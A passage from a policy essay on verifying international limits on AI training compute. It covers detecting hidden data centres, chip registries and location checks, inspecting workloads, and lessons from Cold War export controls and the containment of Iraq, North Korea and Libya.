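The paper concludes that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody hides them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. If a state does hide them, outsiders cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They would therefore probably notice a site with 29,000 H100s if the state didn't try to hide it, but they couldn't be sure of finding it if the state did.

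The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It relies heavily on one researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. They add that intelligence agencies may do better than public research. They also calculate an upper limit on hidden chips from sales data. More work could probably trace the owners of many of the 4.5 million chips not yet accounted for, leaving about a million. That is enough for more than thirty simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, but nothing suggests that one state has them all.

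MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a slightly more optimistic assessment. It describes sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents as hard to hide and says intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000, the large ones within days or weeks. But the treaty would require monitoring for any group of more than 16 H100s, a threshold over 600 times lower than 10,000. For most sizes between those two figures, monitoring would have to depend on sales records and informers.

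The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is even more optimistic. *Introducing Plan A*, which describes the group's proposal for a joint American and Chinese slowdown, estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. But the remaining 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count is about 300,000, ten times as many as the training run needs. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that many of the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the group remains substantially uncertain. The 98.5% estimate also assumes that both governments want the search to succeed.

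A state might hide a data centre in an unusual place, such as under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that the main obstacle is maintenance, because large training runs need people to repair hardware constantly. The paper also argues that intelligence agencies should have a good chance of detecting such a site during construction, since few companies make suitable pressure vessels and ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions.

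Spreading the chips out looks more practical than sinking them. Thirty sites with 1,000 chips each could pass for ordinary buildings. Training one model across them would be slow because the chips have to exchange results, but researchers are developing methods that need much less communication. However, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised run has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale. It also cites an estimate that training a frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could recruit in secret.

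### What nuclear inspections achieved

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the closest precedent for inspections. Under the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, states declare their nuclear material and where they keep it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then measure the material, check the layout of each plant and install surveillance equipment. To find undeclared plants, they rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which they follow up with visits. The United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles by satellite, and later also by inspection. For nuclear tests, an international network of 300 stations monitors for explosions and samples the air.

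According to Baker, the strongest system of each kind has had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. An earlier version of the international safeguards focused on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, including Iraq's.

The record is encouraging, but it would not include violations that nobody discovered. States also choose whether to accept the strongest inspections, so the ones that do may be those with the least to hide.

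Baker considers only AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips. He argues that preparation could reduce the difficulties of verification to ones that nuclear inspectors have already managed, and he roughly estimates that inspections would cost no more than states accept for nuclear plants. But the preparation is substantial. Engineers would need to develop ways to check chips without exposing their owners' data, and governments would need to start with a limited system that they could expand quickly.

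### Inventories and inspections for chips

AI inspections would begin with a state declaring how many chips it has and where they are. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide registry and a chain of custody, so that each chip has a recorded owner from the factory onwards. Nobody has built such a registry. Governments could probably register new chips, because only a few companies make them, but millions of older chips are already in use.

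An inventory can reveal missing chips only if inspectors can tell real chips from dummies. The men charged in the Super Micro case allegedly used dummy servers to get past auditors. Inspectors could pick servers at random and have each one run a calculation that only the real hardware could finish in time.

RAND's paper suggests inspecting buildings for hidden rooms and visiting suspicious sites that the state has not declared. American officials already make end-use checks, but no international inspectorate for AI exists. Surprise visits would also be less effective than they are against nuclear plants. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth long after the material has gone, but servers leave no such residue. Two men with a van could remove sixteen H100s before the inspectors arrived.

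### Checking where a chip is

A chip's location can also be checked over a network. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the answer comes back in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most

200,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 500 km away

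Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, too far for a signal to make the round trip in 5 milliseconds, so a chip that answers a Singapore server that quickly is not in Shenzhen. Delaying the answer can only make the chip look further away. The check is less useful between neighbouring countries. A 5-millisecond reply to a server in Dubai would place a chip within about 500 kilometres, an area that includes part of southern Iran, so only a faster reply would show that the chip was still in the Emirates. A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could also answer from a computer in Dubai while the real chip worked in Tehran.

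Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind. Customers could choose whether to install it, so a smuggler would leave it off. To work against a state that refuses inspection, the check would have to be compulsory, and the chip would have to stop working if the check failed. One proposal, offline licensing, would make each chip shut down unless it regularly received a new code from the manufacturer or a regulator. This would not require access to the buyer's territory, but it would not affect chips already sold without it.

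### Tamper evidence

Location checks and registries are reliable only if nobody has altered the chip. Nuclear inspectors routinely use seals, cameras and enclosures that show damage when opened to detect tampering. The same equipment could show that someone had opened an AI server, moved it or connected an undeclared cable. A skilled opponent may be able to copy a seal or feed a camera old pictures. Inspectors also have to return to check the equipment, and if the government expels them, a broken seal adds nothing to what the expulsion already suggested. The basic equipment is old and reliable, but protection for AI servers against a state's own engineers still needs development and testing.

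### Checking what a data centre is computing

Some agreements would allow a data centre to run models but forbid it to train them. Inspectors would then have to check what its chips were being used for. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report how much compute or which training methods a job used, without revealing the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, instead considers tapping the network cables to take a digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a group of chips. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the contents.

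The owner later supplies the inputs and the program for a random sample of jobs. A separate computer reruns those jobs, and inspectors check that the results match the fingerprints. If inspectors rerun one job in a thousand, an owner who disguises 1,000 jobs has a 63% chance of being caught. With 5,000 disguised jobs, far fewer than a large training run would involve, the chance is over 99%.

This arithmetic assumes that a mismatch means cheating. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a proposed design for such a system, objected that a mismatch might have an innocent cause. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding, so honest reruns don't always match exactly. Developers can remove much of this variation, but training is harder to reproduce than running a finished model.

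Work that looks legitimate can also contribute to a forbidden project. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, uses much of its compute to run the model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that generates these attempts on the 95% of its chips under inspection, then trains on them with a hidden 5%. Based on about a week's research, it concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* similarly argues that inspectors cannot rely on totals, such as the share of compute that goes to training, and need evidence about individual jobs.

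The technology is at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot system for rerunning computations on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. The test used real hardware, but the account is the developer's own, and verifying one rack is much easier than verifying 29,000 chips in a data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

No single check has to be perfect if several work together. RAND's paper proposes six layers. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer caught half of all violations and the layers failed independently, fewer than 2% of violations would escape all six. In a police state, though, the same security service could intimidate whistleblowers, coach the people inspectors interview and restrict the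 inspectors' movements, so the three human layers might fail together.

### Finding compute does not reveal its purpose

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* calls computing power much more dual-use than fissile material or even DNA synthesis tools. Uranium enriched to 90% has few peaceful uses, but a hall of H100s has many. Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a chatbot or a model for planning air strikes, and the same model might do both.

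Outsiders often do not know who is using a data centre, even in the United States, where permits and company accounts are public. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a data centre in Nebraska draws 237 MW and holds 199,000 H100-equivalents, but it labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal the user, because companies sometimes keep rental deals secret.

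Procurement notices can reveal a system's military purpose by showing that an army ordered it, and a human source can say which officers receive its output. Training data can also be evidence, because a civilian company has little reason to collect thousands of labelled images of foreign warships. But the general models that armies adopt from civilian companies may show no sign of a military purpose during training, so an agreement that banned "military AI" would be very hard to check. A limit on the size of all training runs, whatever their purpose, would be easier to check, although it would also restrict harmless work.

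### Inspections reassure rivals and expose targets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in their 2020 article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state can endanger itself by being transparent about its weapons. Its rival needs to see enough to be confident that the state isn't cheating, but may learn from the same information where the weapons are and how to destroy them. If reassuring the rival takes more information than the state can safely reveal, they cannot agree, even if both would prefer a deal to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

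A list of data centres would help an attacker choose targets, particularly if other states have proposed to deter AI projects by sabotaging them. Inspectors might also learn how to steal a model or copy a training method. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) notes that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that expose too much of their capabilities.

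Baker replies that states have accepted greater risks. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. But both superpowers had nuclear-armed submarines that would survive an attack on those bases. A small state with two data centres and no nuclear weapons has no such protection. The state that others most want to inspect may therefore have a good reason to refuse inspection, whether or not it is cheating.

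The trade-off is milder for very large sites, because foreign satellites have probably found them already and disclosure adds little to the danger. For a hidden site, however, disclosing the location creates the danger. Engineers can also make inspections less revealing. The signal-delay check, for example, can confirm that chips are in a particular region without giving an address. In later work with Tristan Volpe, Vaynman argued that agreements are hardest for technologies that are widespread in both the military and civilian sectors and whose uses in the two are hard to tell apart, a description that closely fits AI.

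### The case that software defeats verification

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that nuclear verification worked because inspectors could measure physical things. In the 1980s a treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz say that no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet offer evidence that all experts would accept.

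Weapons software is harder still to inspect. A drone that needs a pilot's permission to fire may become autonomous after a software update. If its model has 10 million parameters of one byte each, the file is only 10 megabytes, and its owner can delete it before an inspection and restore it afterwards. Inspectors would have to examine every drone continuously, which no army at war would allow. In the Oxford Martin report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) considers many AI agreements workable but expects detailed rules on mobile AI devices in weapons to face severe political challenges.

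The sceptics' argument also gets stronger over time for large models. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 29,000 H100s 100 days now would take about 9,700 in a year and 1,100 in three, running for the same time. The site would shrink from one that satellites can probably find to one that looks like a hotel. More efficient chips would speed this up.

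Sceptics of verification are probably right about drones and other small systems. They are less convincing about frontier models, because training one still takes buildings, power and tens of thousands of chips. Inspectors would need to establish only that nobody is training a model above an agreed size, not understand how the model works. But a limit meant to prevent a particular dangerous capability would have to fall every year, as better algorithms made that capability achievable with less computing power. Eventually the limit would cover sites too small to find, and how soon depends on how fast algorithms improve.

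### What an alarm would justify

Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a state has a covert programme. Their monitoring raises an alarm in 80% of cases when a programme exists and in 10% of cases when none does. These figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured the real ones. Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 states would have a programme and 80 of them would set off an alarm. Of the 900 innocent states, 90 would also set one off. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

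80 ÷ (80 + 90) ≈ 47%

If there is no alarm, 20 guilty states remain among 830 quiet ones, so the chance of a covert programme falls to about 2%.

An alarm would justify steps that do little harm if it is false, such as pointing more satellites at the site, questioning suppliers, asking for an inspection and delaying chip sales. It would not justify an attack, because more than half of such alarms are false, and threats might still restrain a state that does have a programme. In the earlier example, the chance that a state could not be deterred was 20%. Multiplying that by the 47% chance that an alarm is real gives about a 9% chance that the state has a programme and cannot be deterred. This is close to the 10% chance in the example, at which an attack that did 100 units of harm was not worth making.

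Detecting no covert programme would justify relying on threats and routine monitoring, but not ending the monitoring. The lack of detection is weaker evidence if the state is good at hiding. If concealment halves the detection rate to 40%, there is still a 7% chance that a covert programme exists when none is detected.

A second alarm from an equally accurate, independent source would raise the probability from 47% to 88%. Agreement between two agencies would add almost nothing if both had heard the same story from the same defector. Before the Iraq war, for example, several American reports about mobile biological laboratories depended heavily on one man, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up.

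Refusing an inspection after the first alarm is also evidence, but its strength depends on how often innocent states refuse. If 90% of guilty states would refuse and only 20% of innocent ones, a refusal raises the probability of guilt from 47% to 80%. If 60% of innocent states would also refuse because they fear an attack, it rises only to 57%. A promise not to use inspections for targeting could therefore make a refusal more informative, if the state believed it.

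False alarms become a much bigger problem when analysts search a whole country. If one of 10,000 buildings hides a data centre and each of the others has a 10% chance of raising an alarm, there will be about 1,000 false alarms and at most one real one. Analysts would do better to start with a tip or a missing shipment and use satellites to check the few places that might be connected to it.

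## What containment has achieved against other weapons programmes

Containment usually combines several measures. A coalition can refuse to sell a state what it needs to build a weapon, seize shipments on the way (interdiction), inspect the state's sites, promise to defend its neighbours and prepare to respond to any use of the weapon. Western governments used different mixtures of these measures against the Soviet Union, Iraq, North Korea and Libya. These cases are imperfect precedents for containing AI weapons programmes that cannot be deterred, because none involved AI weapons and the Soviet Union and Libya sometimes responded to threats.

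### The embargo on Soviet computing

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members met in Paris to agree on lists of goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc without permission, including computers, software and machine tools. They wanted to keep their lead in military technology while allowing most other trade. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of what CoCom can teach about export controls on China, describes CoCom as an informal arrangement with no treaty status.

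The Soviet Union did stay behind in computing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated that the American lead ranged from three years in internal memory to more than ten years in the best magnetic storage. An American company had delivered the first commercial supercomputer in 1976, and the CIA expected no Soviet equivalent before 1985. The gap in quantity was even larger. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

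The Soviet Union still obtained a great deal of Western equipment. In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave the West internal Soviet records of the effort to acquire Western technology. According to the National Academies' 1987 study *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, the records listed more than 3,500 requests for hardware and documents that Soviet agencies had satisfied between 1976 and 1980, about half of all requests. About 70% of the items were under export control. One West German dealer, Richard Mueller, at one point ran more than 75 companies to disguise his purchases.

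The best-known breach involved milling machines that Toshiba Machine of Japan and a Norwegian state company sold to a Soviet buyer. American analysts discovered in 1987 that the Soviet navy had used them to make quieter submarine propellers. The machines cost about $17 million, according to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. Toshiba Machine had turned the Soviets down until it learned that French companies were selling them similar equipment.

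Analysts disagree about how much of the Soviet lag CoCom caused. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics contributed to a lead of two to five years, but he was judging his own programme. The economist Philip Hanson thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint. In a 1986 report cited by Merton, the CIA put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind and considered export controls only "possibly" a factor. The size of the lag is also uncertain, since the Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 by the mid-1980s, about half the CIA's figure.

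Better evidence comes from technology that the Soviet Union bought lawfully. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory for plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that resists radiation. The factory was rated to produce 180 million bits in 18 months, but it produced fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months. The CIA attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metal. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. Factory managers had little reason to risk missing their production quotas by trying something new.

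Some writers give the embargo more credit. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* considers it a success. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* agrees, but adds that the communist economies had largely isolated themselves from the West by choice. Cappiello (2010), in a history thesis, argues that Western controls and the policies the Soviets adopted in response together widened the gap far more than anyone had expected. CoCom probably lengthened a lag that central planning would have produced anyway, but nobody can now establish by how many years.

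The embargo also affected the Soviet armed forces less than the rest of the country. The CIA believed that Moscow had enough computers for high-priority projects that needed only a few, and that other users would suffer the shortages. But it expected the Soviet lag in computing to hamper missile defence and large command systems, which needed fast computers and storage. A government short of AI chips could likewise supply its weapons laboratories first, so a national shortage may be a poor guide to what its army lacks.

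The National Academies panel judged that a complete embargo was possible only for very expensive items that exist in small numbers, such as supercomputers. AI chips don't fit that description, since some 20 million exist. A cluster of 29,000 chips is more like a supercomputer, but smugglers can deliver it in pieces. The panel also thought that losing a few units of most products hardly mattered, because copying them required a manufacturing process that the Soviet Union lacked. The same reasoning applies to AI chips but not to AI models, because a single stolen file is enough to reproduce a model without a factory.

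CoCom also had an easier target than China. Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than about 10% of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology than Soviet ones were, and that scarcity may be speeding up their innovation. The claim about absorbing technology is well supported, but the effect of scarcity is harder to establish because the same companies might have progressed faster with more chips.

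### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The sanctions it had imposed in August 1990 would stay until Iraq complied. These sanctions stopped nearly all of Iraq's trade for six years. From 1996 Iraq could sell oil, but the money went into a UN-controlled account that paid for food and other approved goods. Over ten years, a multinational naval force searched more than 12,000 vessels in the northern Gulf. American and British aircraft patrolled much of the country, and American troops in the region were ready to respond if Iraq threatened Kuwait again.

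The sanctions scholars Lopez and Cortright (2004) assembled the evidence that this combination worked. Inspectors disposed of 480,000 litres of chemical agent, accounted for all but two of Iraq's 819 banned Scud missiles, and in 1996 demolished its main plant for making biological weapons. Iraqi military spending fell from over $15 billion in 1989 to less than $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s. Smuggling and kickbacks brought the government about $10 billion between 1997 and 2002, but it spent most of that on the existing army, the security services, palaces and bribes.

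Each measure made the others more effective. Iraq rejected permanent monitoring in 1991 but accepted it two years later because it wanted the sanctions lifted. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN inspectors, called the sanctions his stick and the prospect of lifting them his carrot. In August 1995, an Israeli tip led the CIA to 115 missile gyroscopes passing through Jordan, and American officers seized them. A month later, inspectors recovered another shipment from the bottom of the Tigris, where Iraqi officials had dumped it.

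But outsiders could not tell that the weapons were gone. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them in 1991 without keeping records that inspectors could check, and it had lied so often that few believed its later denials. Western governments took each new discovery as a sign that more remained hidden. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and for four years Washington relied heavily on defectors for information. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and made 237 visits to 148 sites in four months. They found no revived nuclear, chemical or biological programme, but the United States and its allies still invaded.

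Lopez and Cortright credit the success mainly to sanctions. But the inspectors did the dismantling, and wartime bombing had already damaged many of the sites. Sanctions probably mattered most in making Iraq admit inspectors and in preventing it from rebuilding. This fits the post-war finding that Saddam Hussein wanted to rearm once sanctions ended.

Analysts also disagree about whether containment could have lasted. Pollack argued in 2004 that it was close to collapse and that Saddam would eventually have rebuilt his weapons. Lopez and Cortright reply that in May 2002 the Security Council approved narrower "smart" sanctions, aimed at weapons and their components, which restored much of the lost support. The new system was tested for less than a year. Lopez and Cortright had also changed their emphasis. *Suspend Sanctions Against Iraq* (Cortright and Lopez 1999) had argued that the costs to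 Iraqis and to the UN far outweighed the gains at the time.

Those costs are disputed. Lopez and Cortright attribute hundreds of thousands of child deaths to sanctions and war damage together. A letter in The Nation's *Killing Sanctions in Iraq* criticises Cortright's earlier figure of 350,000 for leaving out older children and adults. Rubin, in *Sanctions on Iraq*, traces the often-quoted total of a million to the Iraqi government. In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that this government had manipulated the survey behind the highest estimates, and that later surveys found no lasting surge in child deaths. The largest figures are therefore probably wrong. Few deny that the sanctions impoverished ordinary Iraqis, and Dobbins (2004), in *'Oil for Food' Worked*, credits the oil-for-food programme with feeding them while preventing rearmament.

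Chip controls are much narrower and would not cause hardship on this scale. A coalition could also count and dismantle AI chips roughly as inspectors did with missiles. It would have far more trouble with AI models, because no state could prove that it had deleted every copy, just as Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed all its anthrax.

### North Korea's route to the bomb

Nuclear bombs need either plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched uranium. In 1992 international inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its small reactor at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger ones. In return it was to receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material.

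North Korea's freeze lasted eight years. The CIA estimated in 2002 that the country's two larger reactors, once finished, could have made about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year. At six kilograms each, that is enough for about 45 bombs a year. North Korea never completed either reactor, so the agreement probably prevented a much larger arsenal.

It did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the United States and its partners stopped delivering the fuel oil. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first weapon in October 2006. UN sanctions over the nuclear programme began only that month, and the harshest came in 2016 and 2017. North Korea had tested three bombs before then, and it tested three more in those two years,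 the last of them many times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

North Korea's nuclear programme needed few imports that export controls could block. The country mined its own uranium and based its first large reactor on a publicly available British design from the 1950s. It bought some centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, then developed the technology further. When the American physicist Siegfried Hecker visited Yongbyon in 2010, his hosts showed him a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges.

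The physicist R. Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that this problem is general. He found that several countries had built basic centrifuges with small teams and little outside help, and concluded that supply controls could no longer be the main barrier to the bomb. His conclusion may understate the effect of controls on weaker countries, as Libya's experience suggests, but it describes North Korea well.

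Politics also limited what sanctions could achieve. China, which has usually accounted for more than 90% of North Korea's recorded trade, did not want its neighbour to collapse, and it enforced the sanctions unevenly. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them. The North Korean leadership had kept its weapons programme through a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, so further hardship for the population was unlikely to change its mind.

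In his 2023 book *Hinge Points*, Hecker makes a serious case that the United States gave up a working policy when it ended the freeze on North Korea's plutonium over an enrichment effort that was years from producing a bomb. North Korea then used the released plutonium for its first weapons. Critics answer that its secret enrichment showed it had never intended to disarm. Both claims may be true, in which case the freeze was useful as containment even if it could never have led to disarmament.

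An Nvidia chip would be much harder for North Korea to copy than a 1950s reactor, because no state can make advanced chips from local materials and published designs alone. Denial should therefore work better against its AI hardware than it did against its bomb, provided China and Russia do not supply the chips. But North Korea could download a published AI model with less effort than any step in its nuclear programme required.

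### Libya and the Khan network

Libya had much less industry than North Korea and tried to buy a whole programme. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and run Pakistan's enrichment programme. He later sold the technology through a network of companies and middlemen in several countries. In 1997 the network supplied Libya with 20 complete centrifuges and parts for about 200 more, and Libya later ordered 10,000 of a better model. It also bought drawings for a bomb.

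British and American intelligence services had sources inside the network. In October 2003 they followed thousands of centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia through Dubai to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. Germany and Italy helped divert the ship to the Italian port of Taranto. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The following month an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents to Tennessee.

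The Bush administration credited its invasion of Iraq and the seizure of the ship. But Libya had approached Britain in March 2003, just before the invasion and seven months before the seizure. In a 2005 article, the political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock instead emphasise years of sanctions and diplomacy, during which the United States stopped seeking regime change and offered benefits for each concession. Muammar Qaddafi's government needed foreign investment in its ageing oil industry, and trade was worth more to it than a weapons programme that had produced no working enrichment plant in more than 20 years.

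The seizure probably affected how much Libya gave up, because once Qaddafi knew that the other side had tracked his suppliers, he could not safely hide part of the programme. Another container from the same ship still reached Libya in March 2004, when the Libyan government reported it.

A partial seizure can do more damage to an enrichment programme than to an AI programme. Libya had not obtained the fast-spinning rotors for its new centrifuges, and without them the other parts could not enrich anything. A data centre that loses a tenth of its chips can still do about nine-tenths of its work. The nearest AI equivalent to a missing rotor would be a shortage of the memory or networking equipment that every chip in a cluster needs.

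The network's designs were also easier to copy than its machines. Swiss investigators later found electronic plans for a more compact warhead on network members' computers, and nobody could establish how many copies existed. Even so, a buyer of those plans needed years of work and a supply of uranium or plutonium to build a weapon, whereas a buyer of a finished AI model needs only chips to run it.

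In 2011 rebels overthrew and killed Qaddafi with the help of NATO air strikes. North Korea's foreign ministry had already said that Libya's disarmament was a trick to prepare for an attack. Whatever the real motive for the intervention, the next government offered the same bargain will probably demand stronger guarantees.

### Why the results differed

| Programme | Few suppliers | Slow substitution at home | Visible to outsiders | Lasting political support | Target valued something else more |
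|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computing | Yes, at the top end | Yes | Partly | Long, but with thousands of exceptions | No |
| Iraq | Yes, for weapons parts | Yes | Yes, until inspectors left in 1998 | Fading by the late 1990s | Probably, the end of sanctions |
| North Korea | No | No | Partly | Weak in China, later in Russia | No |
| Libya | Yes, mainly one network | Very slow | Yes, through sources in the network | Mostly | Yes, trade and investment |
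| AI chips | Yes | Slow in China, almost absent in small states | At large sites | Uncertain | Depends on the state |
| Copied models | No, once published | Not needed | Rarely | Little use after release | Depends on the state |

Four cases are too few to calculate how much each condition matters. The most useful comparison is between North Korea and Libya, because both bought centrifuges from Khan and faced sanctions. North Korea could make most of what it needed, had a protector next door and saw the bomb as a guarantee of survival. Libya could make very little and wanted to sell more oil. Scarce inputs and a better alternative to the bomb made a large difference, although without the alternative Libya might have kept trying despite the scarcity.

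Having few suppliers does not help for long if they disagree. CoCom members asked for thousands of exceptions to its export controls each year during the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved. The United States asked for many of them, and its allies followed. The same could happen with controls on AI chips, especially because the coalition restricting China has no equivalent of CoCom's regular meetings, in which one decision applied to every member. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and each decides for itself what to license.

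How much the target state values the weapon may matter more than any of this. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. States largely gave up chemical weapons but not nuclear ones, although nuclear weapons are far more terrible. Their article is about agreements, but it also helps explain why Libya gave up its weapons programme and North Korea did not. If leaders come to see frontier AI as essential to their survival, containing it will be more like containing North Korea's programme, and there may be no offer that would persuade them to give it up.

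Another difference is the time available to build controls. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force. The delay was tolerable because few countries could build a bomb in the meantime. If the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls to a third each year, then even if a control system takes only five years to build, programmes will by then need less than 1% of the original compute. This supports Baker's advice to start with a limited system, as the strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones.

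### Slowing a programme and limiting its use

Containment failed to stop North Korea from getting the bomb, but North Korea has never used one in war. South Korea has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1953 and hosts tens of thousands of American troops, and a nuclear attack by the North would almost certainly end its regime. These protections existed before the North had the bomb and did not depend on preventing it from getting one. Similarly, CoCom's export controls may have slowed Soviet progress in computing, while NATO gave the Soviet Union reasons not to attack.

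The protection covers only some kinds of aggression. In 2010 a South Korean warship sank, killing 46 sailors, and an international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo. Later that year North Korea shelled a South Korean island, killing four people. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons and may have expected them to limit any retaliation. A coalition that focuses on preventing the worst use of a weapon can therefore leave smaller attacks unanswered.

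This weakness would be greater with AI. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but an army may use AI every day to sort intelligence or guide drones. A cyberattack may leave doubt about who ordered it or whether AI played any part. Threats are more likely to prevent a few conspicuous acts, such as disabling a country's power grid, than routine military use of AI.

The history of restraint in war suggests that such lines should be simple. Lamberth and Scharre report that complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. They also cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. In 1940 German bombers that had flown off course hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both sides' restraint over bombing cities collapsed.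 An AI system that hits a forbidden target by accident could have the same effect, so a limit on use needs a quick way to explain mistakes as well as a threat.

### Defence when denial fails

If a state obtains the AI that others tried to deny it, those others can still reduce the harm it does. Frelinger and Mueller build their strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), called AGI Rideout, around this possibility. Many governments fear that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and permanent advantage. The strategy tries to ensure that the United States keeps its options open and avoids a strategic disaster, whoever is ahead in the race to AGI. It does not try to win the race or slow it.

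Under the plan, the United States would make its AI sector more resilient, so that an attack could not easily cripple it, and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces as they change. Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Missile submarines, for example, could not stop a first strike, but they made it pointless because they would survive to retaliate. Backup data centres, separated networks and forces that can fight without their usual computers might play a similar part. Much of this would require no cooperation from the rival, whereas Mazarr's proposal also relies on mutual restraint and assurance.

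Resilience also makes threats more effective. In the earlier example, a state with a 20% chance of being punished would give up a gain of 100 only if the punishment meant losing more than 400. If better defences halve the gain it expects, a loss of just over 200 is enough.

Denial can give governments time to build these defences, but the delay helps only if they use it. Suppose an advanced model could break into 1,000 power and water companies, and engineers can secure 40% of those still vulnerable each year. After a two-year delay, 360 would still be exposed, compared with all 1,000 if nobody did the repairs. AI can help with the repairs because a model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the company that has to fix them. The defender still has to install the repair everywhere, because an attacker needs only one place where it is missing.

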